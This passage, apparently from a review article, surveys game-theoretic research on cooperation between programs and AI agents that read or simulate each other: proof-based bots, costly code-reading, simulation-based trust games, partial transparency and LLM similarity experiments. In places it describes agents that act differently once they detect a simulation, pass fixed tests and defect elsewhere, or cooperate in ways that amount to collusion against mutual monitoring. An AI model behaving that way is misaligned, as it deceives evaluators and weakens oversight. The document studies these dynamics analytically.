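Random matching as defined here involves pairs, but users of a shared online service may depend on many strangers at once. The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't extend easily to such groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, simulations multiply faster than they end. With ε at 10 per cent, the process has only a one-in-nine chance of finishing.

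Their solution gives every program the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players with one or more numbers removed from the start of the sequence, so every simulated program has a lower count than the program that runs it. All the simulations therefore end, and storing results for reuse keeps the expected running time finite.

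The programs in effect play a repeated game in simulation before they act once in reality, and their strategies can depend on the whole simulated history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs with any number of players, so they can sustain the same range of payoffs as patient players in a repeated game.

Without shared random numbers, programs cannot coordinate their punishment of a defector, and a defector can exploit this. In one example, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally, but a pirate who defects can take 14. The other two can punish the defector effectively only if both hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose one pirate's program uses private random numbers to defect with probability 3/4. The other two each detect this in their own simulations with probability 3/4, but independently, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The first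 pirate then earns 10.75 pieces on average instead of 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

The folk theorem still holds without shared randomness when each player's choice adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others choose. Donation games meet this condition, but a service that slows down sharply once demand passes a limit does not.

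Filan was concerned that everyone would have to agree on the same random numbers and the same way of using them. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the new method. The programs still finish if their values of ε differ slightly, but their interaction no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

An agent's owner could display FairBot's code but run DefectBot, just as a mimic gives the secret handshake and then defects. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Tournament organisers can run the submitted code themselves to ensure that it matches what other programs read, but a partner has no such assurance when an agent runs on its owner's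 servers.

The check doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose it exposes a fake with probability w and never accuses an honest program. Fakes then do worse than honest FairBots when w exceeds c/b, the same threshold as for reciprocators that sometimes recognise defectors. But w could fall as owners learn how the check works.

### From short programs to neural networks

FairBot and its relatives fit in a few lines of code, whereas a modern AI agent runs on a neural network with a vast number of learned parameters. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proof-based programs partly as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons to believe something about each other. Critch and colleagues argue that their results could extend beyond formal logic if the agents can represent chains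 of reasoning and the resources those chains require. Nobody has shown that language models reason about each other in a way that meets those conditions.

Simulation avoids proofs, but it requires access to everything that affects the partner's choice. For an LLM agent, that includes the model's parameters, the prompt, the agent's memory and the results of any tools it uses. Oesterheld mentions a player who knows its partner's prompt but either doesn't know the model's parameters or can't do much with them. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real encounter. Cooper and colleagues' programs meet this condition by design, but an agent that can look up the time or check its account balance might not.

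### Too many equilibria

Reading code makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, using programs that compare code as CliqueBot does. In one equilibrium that Oesterheld described to Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first player earns 0.8 and the second earns 2.4. The first player accepts this because if it submitted any other program, the second player's program would defect and leave it with 0. The second player could cooperate just over one third of the time, and the first would still do better by accepting.

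Oesterheld has mixed feelings about folk theorems, which game theorists often regard as good news, because some of the equilibria are very bad for some players and having more equilibria makes it harder to agree on one. He suggests that players who see less of each other's code might have fewer equilibria to choose from. FairBot and PrudentBot avoid the problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperate fully with each other. Barasz and colleagues found that similar programs leave players with a bargaining problem in games with several ways to cooperate.

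Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since an owner whose partner submits DefectBot can earn at most 0. But it is less secure here than in the models where agents see nothing or only a record. A lone FairBot among DefectBots also earns 0, and it earns b − c whenever it meets another FairBot. Even a few FairBots therefore earn more than the defectors, and their share grows. This assumes that reading source code doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. If it did, a lone FairBot would earn less than the DefectBots.

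## What happens when reading the other program costs something

In a model analysed by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, cooperation usually survives even when reading a partner's code has a cost. The cost threatens cooperation because, if nearly everyone runs FairBot, an owner does better by switching to CooperateBot, which also gets its partners to cooperate but doesn't read their code. CooperateBots should therefore spread until DefectBots can exploit them, which makes even a tiny reading cost seem enough to destroy cooperation.

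### A charge for each level of reasoning

The payoffs in Garrabrant's model are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so b = 2 and c = 1. The model also subtracts a small penalty ε from a program's payoff for every level of reasoning in its code. The penalty is zero for CooperateBot and DefectBot, ε for FairBot, and 2ε for PrudentBot, because PrudentBot's second test also involves reasoning about what can be proved.

The table gives the row program's payoff against each partner, after the charge.

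| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 − ε | 1 − ε | 2 − ε | 2 − ε |
| PrudentBot | 3 − 2ε | 1 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε |

The highest number in each column shows the best reply to that partner. CooperateBot is the best reply to FairBot, so two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. DefectBot is the best reply to CooperateBot and to itself, and FairBot is the best reply to PrudentBot. Therefore, if each owner must choose a single one of these four programs, the only equilibrium is for both to choose DefectBot. Garrabrant believed this holds for every program of the same proof-based type but did not prove it.

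### A mix of three programs

Owners can also choose among programs at random, or a population can contain several programs. If there are no DefectBots, we can calculate from the table the shares at which the other three programs earn the same.

- Every partner cooperates with FairBot, so it earns 2 − ε.
- CooperateBot earns 2 from every partner except PrudentBot, which gives it 0. It does as well as FairBot when PrudentBot's share is ε/2.
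- PrudentBot earns 2 − 2ε, plus 1 more whenever it meets a CooperateBot. It does as well as FairBot when CooperateBot's share is ε.
- FairBot makes up the remaining 1 − 3ε/2.

All three programs then earn 2 − ε, which is what they would earn if everyone ran FairBot. A DefectBot would earn 1 + 2ε, which is less if ε is below 1/3.

With ε = 0.02, the population is 97 per cent FairBot, 2 per cent CooperateBot and 1 per cent PrudentBot. Each program earns 1.98, while a DefectBot would earn 1.04. A PrudentBot exploits a CooperateBot in only one encounter in 2,500, so reading accounts for nearly all of the 0.02 by which the average payoff falls short of the 2 earned from mutual cooperation.

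CooperateBots are free-riders because they benefit from the FairBots' deterrence of defectors without incurring the cost of reading programs. FairBots free-ride too, since they cooperate with CooperateBots and leave PrudentBots to penalise them. PrudentBot's gain from exploiting CooperateBots covers its extra reading cost, so there is no need for an endless chain of agents penalising those who fail to penalise others.

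In other donation games, CooperateBot's share is ε/c and PrudentBot's is ε/b, because when the two meet, PrudentBot saves c by defecting and CooperateBot loses b. With b = 3, c = 1 and the same charge of 0.02, two PrudentBots in every 300 agents are enough.

Garrabrant also proved that no other proof-based program can score higher against this mix. PrudentBot already gets the highest payoff possible against each of the three partners, so another program could do better only by incurring a smaller penalty for reasoning. Only CooperateBot and DefectBot incur no penalty. A program that uses one level of reasoning would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect on CooperateBot to do better, and Garrabrant showed that one level isn't enough to tell those two apart.

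### How cooperation starts, and why the mix keeps changing

Universal defection is more secure than when reading is free. In a population of only FairBots and DefectBots, a FairBot earns 1 − ε plus the share of FairBots, and a DefectBot earns 1. FairBots therefore spread only if their share is above ε. At exactly ε, both programs earn 1 and the population is in equilibrium, but one extra FairBot would tip it towards cooperation, and one extra DefectBot towards defection. With ε = 0.02, a population of 1,000 needs more than 20 FairBots for cooperation to spread. If the population had PrudentBots instead of FairBots, they would need twice that share.

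The cooperative mix is unstable too. When Garrabrant simulated replicator dynamics under random matching, the shares of the three programs spiralled slowly away from the equilibrium after a small disturbance. He did not prove that this always happens, but a standard result about replicator dynamics supports it.

The three programs form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. CooperateBot can invade a population of FairBots, PrudentBot can invade CooperateBots, and FairBot can invade PrudentBots. A mix of the three is stable only if the product of the invaders' advantages exceeds the product of the disadvantages for invasions in the opposite direction. The advantages are ε, 1 − 2ε and ε, and the disadvantages are ε, ε and 2 − 2ε. With ε = 0.02, the second product is about twice the first, so the mix is unstable. The same is true in any donation game with a small charge, because the victim of exploitation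 loses b while the exploiter saves only c.

When ε was small, almost every starting mix of the four programs in Garrabrant's simulation led to a large cycle. Most of the time, almost all of the population were FairBots. Eventually CooperateBots became common enough for PrudentBots to exploit, so PrudentBots spread, and then FairBots replaced them. DefectBots remained very rare. The range of starting mixes that ended in universal defection appeared to shrink as ε fell, which fits the threshold for a population of only FairBots and DefectBots.

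The population stays close to all FairBots for long periods because CooperateBots gain at most ε over FairBots. With ε = 0.02 and hardly any PrudentBots, CooperateBots take about 150 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 2 per cent of the population, whereas the defectors in the first section's example took over in about 9.

Garrabrant also tried a rule in which agents joined one at a time and permanently adopted whichever program would earn the most against the existing population. Unless the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots, newcomers alternated among the three cooperative programs and never chose DefectBot. He simulated only four programs and called his write-up a first draft that needed careful checking.

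Under replicator dynamics a program's share never reaches zero, but real populations are finite, so a program can die out during a cycle. In a population of 1,000, the mix contains only ten PrudentBots when ε = 0.02, and a cycle can reduce that number much further. If the PrudentBots die out, nothing stops CooperateBots from replacing FairBots until DefectBots can invade. Cooperation then recovers only if FairBots still make up more than ε of the population once the DefectBots have driven out the CooperateBots. Developers could prevent this by occasionally releasing a new PrudentBot.

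### Higher costs and harder programs

For ε between 1/4 and 1/3, a reader of Garrabrant's draft found another equilibrium, which contains all four programs. DefectBot's share is 1 − 3ε, FairBot's is 1/2, CooperateBot's is ε and PrudentBot's is 2ε − 1/2, and every program earns 1 + 2ε. With ε = 0.3, the shares are 10, 50, 30 and 10 per cent, and every program earns 1.6, compared with 1.7 in the mix without DefectBots. The two mixes become identical at ε = 1/3. The reader had not proved that the new equilibrium withstands other proof-based programs, and expected it to be unstable.

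Another reader objected that the charge should depend on the program being read. FairBot incurs the same charge for reading CooperateBot as for reading another FairBot, although CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is shorter and much easier to analyse. The charge could depend on the length of the proof or the time needed to find it.

If reading CooperateBot or DefectBot were free, while the charges for reading FairBot and PrudentBot stayed the same, the cooperative mix would hardly change. With ε = 0.02, CooperateBot's share would fall from 2 to 1.96 per cent and PrudentBot's from 1 to 0.98 per cent.

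The effect on universal defection would be much larger. If reading were free, FairBots would lose nothing against DefectBots and would gain against each other, so even a few of them could spread. But a program that only looks for proofs of cooperation, as DupocBot does, has to search up to its limit before it gives up on a DefectBot. Defectors could then take the most computation to read, unless the program also looked for a short proof of defection.

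### Paying to simulate a partner

In Garrabrant's model, an owner decides whether to pay for reading when it chooses its program. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let one player pay for a perfect prediction of the other's action. Their main example is a trust game in which Alice can hand $100,000 to an AI system run by a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice keeps her money, neither side gains or loses anything.

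Without simulation, Alice walks away in every equilibrium because she expects Bobble to defect. Suppose she can spend $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and learn what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate and the simulation would be a waste of money, but if she never did, Bobble would defect. There is a second equilibrium in which she simulates only some of the time, and two conditions determine it.

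- Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, or $150,000 by defecting if Alice trusts it without checking. It is indifferent when Alice trusts it blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.
- Simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever it reveals a defection. It is worth exactly $7,000 to her when Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.

In this equilibrium, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Bobble takes her savings only about 1.2 per cent of the time, because Alice usually catches a defection in advance. Alice's blind trust plays the same role as CooperateBot in Garrabrant's mix, and Bobble's occasional defection gives her a reason to keep checking.

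When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice simulates at the same rate. Her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays. If simulation costs $1,000, Bobble defects 1 per cent of the time and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. If it costs more than $20,000, that is more than the arrangement is worth to her, and she walks away.

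Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of games where distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The prisoner's dilemma isn't in that class. They assume that a player who simulates then chooses the action with the highest payoff, which in a donation game is to defect whatever the simulation reveals. FairBot can sustain cooperation in that game because its code commits it to cooperating with a cooperator.

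Simulation can even harm both players when the simulated player needs privacy. In one of the paper's examples, two partners consider starting a business in which one would protect the profits with a password. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, it will steal the money, so the first refuses to join. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

The simulated player can also make simulation useless by acting at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where Alice learns only how likely her partner's robot is to cooperate. In its trust game, each side gains 20 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses 100 and her partner gains 100. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she breaks even by trusting a robot that cooperates five times out of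 six, so her partner has no reason to submit a more cooperative one. Simulating therefore can't earn back its cost, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk away.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with less to gain and much less to lose. In the paper's example, partial trust gives each side 10 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses 25 if it defects. She then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88 per cent of the time, which gives her partner a reason to submit a robot that does. Full trust is profitable for her at that level. In equilibrium, the partner still occasionally submits a robot that always defects, with a probability proportional to the cost of simulation. This makes it worthwhile for Alice to simulate some of the time instead of always choosing partial trust.

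### Agents that stop checking

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can raise its payoff by checking less once the partner has behaved well. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) model this in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, using a donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the partner's by b = 2. Pairs play 50 rounds on average, and finding out what the partner just did lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 per round. Tit for tat checks every round, so two players using it each earn 0.75 per round instead of 1.

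The trusting strategy starts as tit for tat. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates unconditionally and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit for tat. Two players using this strategy earn about 0.93 each per round.

A second new strategy exploits this trust by cooperating until the threshold is reached and then always defecting. Against a partner that checks a quarter of the time, it makes about four undetected defections, worth 8 in total, whereas continued cooperation over the remaining rounds would have been worth about 47. If the partner checked only 2 per cent of the time, the exploiter could expect about 31 undetected defections, worth 61 in total, and would do better than by cooperating.

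Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents that copied successful strategies and occasionally tried a new one. Agents could use either of these two new strategies, play tit for tat, always cooperate, or always defect. The trusting strategy was the most common when checking cost up to about 0.3. Adding both new strategies raised cooperation even when checking cost almost as much as cooperating.

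The outcome depended on how often the trusting strategy kept checking. When it rarely checked, tit for tat prevailed if checking costs were low, exploiters if they were intermediate, and unconditional defectors if they were high. In that case, adding the two new strategies could reduce cooperation at low costs, because careless trust helped exploiters spread. Exploiters also became the most common when matches averaged 20 rounds and the stakes were 1,000 times higher.

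In all three models, agents do better by checking less until there are enough exploiters to make checking worthwhile. How much cooperation survives depends on how the exploiters play against everyone else. PrudentBot exploits only CooperateBots and cooperates with every program that checks, so Garrabrant's mix loses almost no cooperation. The exploiters in Han and colleagues' model end up defecting mutually with any partner that catches them, so cooperation falls more as they spread.

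In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the model to other games and to agents that sometimes make mistakes. They found that checking less often also reduces retaliation for mistakes. Tit for tat retaliates after every accidental defection, which can set off a long series of retaliations, whereas the trusting strategy overlooks mistakes in rounds it doesn't check. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new strategies raised cooperation most when 2 to 3 per cent of actions went wrong. In coordination games, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, the new strategies raised cooperation little unless agents made mistakes. Unconditional cooperators could do well in those games without checking.

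These strategies do not transfer directly to strangers, because an agent that never meets the same partner again cannot build trust in it. Perret and colleagues suggest that a similar strategy could work when agents pay third parties for information about a partner's past. An agent might then buy fewer reports after meeting several honest strangers, but their model does not include this behavior. They also fixed the trust threshold and the checking rate in advance, so the model does not show whether selection would keep the checking rate high enough to deter exploiters.

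An outside penalty can partly replace checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and AI developers, who can save money by releasing unsafe products but risk a fine. Some users adopt a product without checking it. Others check and abandon an unsafe product after one round, so its developer earns revenue from them only once. The population can end up with unsafe products that nobody uses, widely used unsafe products, or widely used safe products. In the model, the safe outcome arises when the fine exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

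Under these payoffs, a large fine may not be enough to make developers choose safety. A developer with no users still pays for safety if its product is safe, but pays nothing if the product is unsafe, so developers have no reason to make AI products safe once users have given up on them. Users who check can try a product without being stuck with an unsafe one. This gives safe developers a way to win users back, provided that checking doesn't reduce users' payoffs too much.

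## Partial views of the other agent's strategy

An agent will rarely have a stranger's full source code, but it may know how the stranger behaved in tests, who built it, or how similar the two agents are. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies how much programs need to know about each other before they cooperate. It starts with programs that read each other's full code, then makes what they can see less precise.

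### Eight programs with full transparency

Agents play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and reading a partner's program does not reduce an agent's payoff. Each owner chooses one of eight programs. Two ignore their partner, two search for proofs, and four simulate how their partner would treat simple test programs.

| Program | Cooperates with |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Everyone |
| DefectBot | Nobody |
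| TitForTatBot | Partners that would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | Partners that would defect against DefectBot |
| OBot | Partners that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Partners that would defect against DefectBot but cooperate with CooperateBot or one other test program |
| DupocBot | Partners it can prove will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Partners it cannot prove will defect against it |

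The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, everyone cooperates and earns 2. The second is a single equilibrium in which owners choose CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. About 61 per cent of encounters end in mutual cooperation, and each owner earns 1.5 on average. In the third, everyone defects and earns 0.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting mixes at random and applied replicator dynamics to see which of these a population would reach. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived every time, and in 955 cases both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived with it.

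CooperateBot and DupocBot can coexist because DupocBot easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate. Every encounter between the two, or between copies of either, therefore ends in mutual cooperation. Both programs earn 2 whatever their shares of the population, so selection favours neither. The same is true of TitForTatBot.

DupocBots must still be common enough to deter exploiters. As in a population of FairBots, DefectBot can spread once CooperateBots exceed two thirds. OBot exploits TitForTatBot, which checks only how a partner treats CooperateBot. OBot earns 3 from each TitForTatBot, 2 from each CooperateBot and nothing from DupocBots. If CooperateBots make up two thirds of the population, TitForTatBots can therefore make up at most two ninths. The remaining ninth is the smallest share of DupocBots in any fully cooperative equilibrium. In a finite population, the shares could drift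 past these limits by chance, because nothing reverses the drift.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with other sets of programs. Adding two "trolls", each of which defects against one particular proof-searching program and cooperates with all others, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. One troll defects only against DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 3 from it while DupocBot earns 0. DupocBots can then become so rare that they take an extremely long time to recover. With two more proof-searching programs added as well, every population again reached full cooperation. One of these programs cooperates much as DupocBot does, but the troll that defects against DupocBot does not defect against it.

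### Acting on a belief about the partner

In the partial version, instead of its partner's code, a program receives a belief that assigns a probability to each of the eight programs the partner could be. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution.

Suppose DupocBot assigns a 60 per cent probability to the other agent being DupocBot, 15 per cent to TitForTatBot and 25 per cent to DefectBot. It would cooperate with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 75 per cent. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.7 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

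The belief gives more probability to programs that resemble the real partner. For behavioural signals, Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. For syntactic signals, they counted the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its length. They adjusted how sharply the belief focused on similar programs to produce transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

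With behavioural signals and caution at 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. When transparency is 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. At that level, an agent is as uncertain about the other agent's strategy as if there were about three equally likely candidates instead of eight.

The jump is sharp because each program either cooperates with a partner or defects, with no option in between. A tiny increase in transparency can lift the total from just below the caution level to just above it, switching the program from defecting to cooperating with that partner.

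| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural signals | Transparency needed, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At caution 0.5, very little information is enough. A behavioural signal only has to reduce the uncertainty to the equivalent of six equally likely candidates, and a syntactic signal to about seven. At caution 1, programs need full transparency, because any weaker signal leaves some probability that the other agent is DefectBot.

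Below these thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where populations cycled and about a fifth of encounters ended in mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also see this kind of cooperation as possible collusion, because some safety methods rely on AI agents checking each other.

The thresholds probably overstate how much information programs need. No two of the eight programs have the same code or behave identically, so the real partner always has the highest probability in the belief. A program that treated the most likely candidate as its partner would be right at any transparency above zero. The tested programs do not do this, so the thresholds reflect their caution as well as the quality of the signal. All programs in a population are also equally cautious, so the experiments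 do not show how cautious each owner would choose to make their program.

### When a signal changes nothing

Some signals cannot support cooperation, however detailed they are. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for players with "undetectable deviations", meaning that a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but takes whichever action the player wants. If both players can do this, neither cooperates in any equilibrium.

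1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and the first one cooperates.
2. By assumption, the first owner could submit another program that defects here but looks the same to the partner.
3. The partner's program would receive the same signal as before, so it would act as before.
4. The first owner would save c and lose nothing, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The same argument applies to the second program, so both must defect. Two DefectBots still form an equilibrium, so the outcome is the same as if neither program had received a signal. The theorem covers owners who each choose a single program, not those who choose at random.

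In practice, a partner may know only how a program behaved on a fixed set of test cases, which lets the owner write a program that passes all of them and defects everywhere else. As with simulation, tests deter this only if the program cannot tell a test from a real encounter.

The theorem also raises doubts about the low thresholds for syntactic signals. Code similarity works as a signal among the eight programs because owners can't choose any others. In an open market, someone could edit DupocBot so that it defects after finding a proof of cooperation. The edited program would always defect, but its code would be almost identical to DupocBot's.

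### Proving that a search has failed

The thresholds also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. When DupocBot meets DBot, it tries to prove that DBot will cooperate. DBot cooperates because it simulates DupocBot against DefectBot and finds that DupocBot defects. But DupocBot defects there only because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot therefore has to prove that this search fails, with a proof no longer than the search's own limit. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists.

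Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and every proof about one becomes an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The researchers checked this and their other outcomes with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

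In their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that no short enough proof exists for DBot, so that DupocBot defects. They then repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption. With full transparency, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. With partial transparency, programs still cooperated when transparency was high, but there was no longer a single transparency threshold. At high caution levels, full cooperation was also possible in some separate ranges of low transparency.

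The same problem affects PrudentBot, which is not among the eight programs. Critch and colleagues had left open how to build a version with limited proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues built one. To cooperate with DupocBot, PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot would defect against DefectBot, which again means proving that a search fails. If that proof is too long, PrudentBot defects against DupocBot and even against its own copies. If the proof is short enough, PrudentBot cooperates with both and can drive out CooperateBot, as the version with unlimited proofs does. Whether CooperateBot and DupocBot coexist therefore depends partly on which programs a researcher includes.

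The stable mix of CooperateBot and DupocBot also depends on agents being able to read each other's strategies without losing any payoff. With the deductions for reading in Garrabrant's model, CooperateBot would earn slightly more than DupocBot, and the mix would no longer be stable.

### Seeing a move instead of a rule

Information about a partner can also reduce cooperation. In *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020), players sometimes see their partner's current choice before making their own. At most one player sees the other's choice in each round, so if both are equally fast on average, each has at most a 0.5 probability of seeing it.

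A chance to see the partner's move before choosing does not help agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent that has seen its partner cooperate can no longer affect the partner's choice, so it gains by defecting. The partner expects this and defects too. Unakafov and colleagues proved that players defect in every equilibrium, whatever the chance of seeing a move.

They also simulated repeated games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which strategies could depend on the previous round and on the partner's current choice, if the player saw it. At low visibility, populations usually cooperated by using a strategy called win–stay, lose–shift, which repeats an action that earned a high payoff and otherwise switches. Its share of the population was 80 per cent when players saw their partner's choice with probability 0.2, but 13 per cent at 0.4 and 4 per cent at 0.5. Cooperation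 became much less common at 0.4 and above.

Leader–Follower was the most successful strategy identified at 0.5, with a share of 18 per cent. The player who moves first defects, and the other sees this and cooperates. Each player leads about half the time, so both average 2.5 points per round, not far below the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

That makes taking turns unusually attractive in this game. When Unakafov and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation above 3.2, cooperative strategies prevailed even at high visibility, though visibility still reduced cooperation somewhat. A donation game with the same other three payoffs would have a payoff of 4 for mutual cooperation, so the steep decline may not occur in donation games.

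Visibility increased cooperation in a different game, where two people prefer different concerts but would rather go together than apart. In that game, a player who sees the other's choice wants to match it, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma who sees the other cooperate wants to defect.

Seeing a partner's rule is more useful because it shows how the partner will respond. Suppose the second mover has a fixed rule of copying the first mover's choice, and the first mover can read that rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first mover earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. If the second mover saw only the first mover's choice and was free to choose its own, both would defect. Unakafov and colleagues suggest that cooperation may suffer because only one player is informed in any round. When programs read each other's code, both are informed and each is bound by its own rule.

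### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents might not need to know each other's rules to cooperate if they know how similar those rules are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) develops this idea. Each owner submits a program whose only input is a number measuring how different the two programs are. A typical program cooperates if the difference is below a threshold and defects otherwise.

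If both owners submit the same program, the difference is zero and both programs cooperate. If one owner submits a defector instead, the programs become less similar. If the difference then exceeds the threshold, the partner also defects, and the owner doesn't benefit from switching. CliqueBot works the same way with a threshold of zero. A higher threshold would allow two programs to cooperate even if one has an extra space in its code. Oesterheld and his co-authors proved that, under some assumptions about the signal, it is rational to cooperate more with similar partners than with dissimilar ones.

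The measure must respond when a program starts to defect. If a defector can keep the difference small, it can deviate undetected and the signal is useless. The model takes the measure as given, so someone still has to find one that works for real agents.

### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026) tested whether LLM agents use such a similarity score. They told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and sampled each decision ten times. The main game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

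When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as in *CoopEval*. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of its decisions, and less often at higher scores.

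Kundu and colleagues explain the general pattern with a new kind of equilibrium, in which an agent that considers changing its action assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability s, the similarity score. In a donation game where both cooperate, an agent that switches to defecting expects (1 − s)b instead of b − c, so it prefers to cooperate if s exceeds c/b. For the payoffs in their experiment, this threshold is one half, somewhat below the scores at which the models cooperated fully.

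This reasoning is controversial because an agent's choice doesn't cause its partner to do anything. Causal decision theory holds the partner's action fixed, so an agent that follows it defects whatever the similarity score. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker, even at 100 per cent similarity. Other models treated the score as the probability that both would choose the same action. Almost all the reasoning appealed to self-interest rather than to the combined welfare of the two players.

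The models often ignored where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told five models that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a partner will behave. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded such scores, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Any agent could obtain such a score and then defect.

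The researchers also calculated real scores for pairs of these five models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. In one version, the score was usually how often the two models gave the same answers. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged their similarity itself. The table shows the models' average payoffs when they then played each other, scaled so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

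| Questions used for the score | Score from comparing answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Decision theory | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The largest difference is in the last row. The models gave very different answers to the exam questions, so a similarity score based on those answers led almost all of them to defect. When they judged each other's work instead, they considered themselves similar despite those differences and cooperated much more. That raised their payoffs in this group, but a partner that only sounds like them could easily exploit them.

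Cooperation based on similarity was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities.

The experiment also leaves out the feature that makes cooperation stable in the setup studied by Oesterheld and his co-authors, where submitting a defector changes the score. In the experiment, a model receives its score before it chooses, and defecting does not change it. In a population with fixed scores, an agent that defected would still receive its partners' help and save c each time. Selection would therefore favour defectors unless someone kept recalculating the scores from the agents' current behaviour.

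### Decision theories under selection

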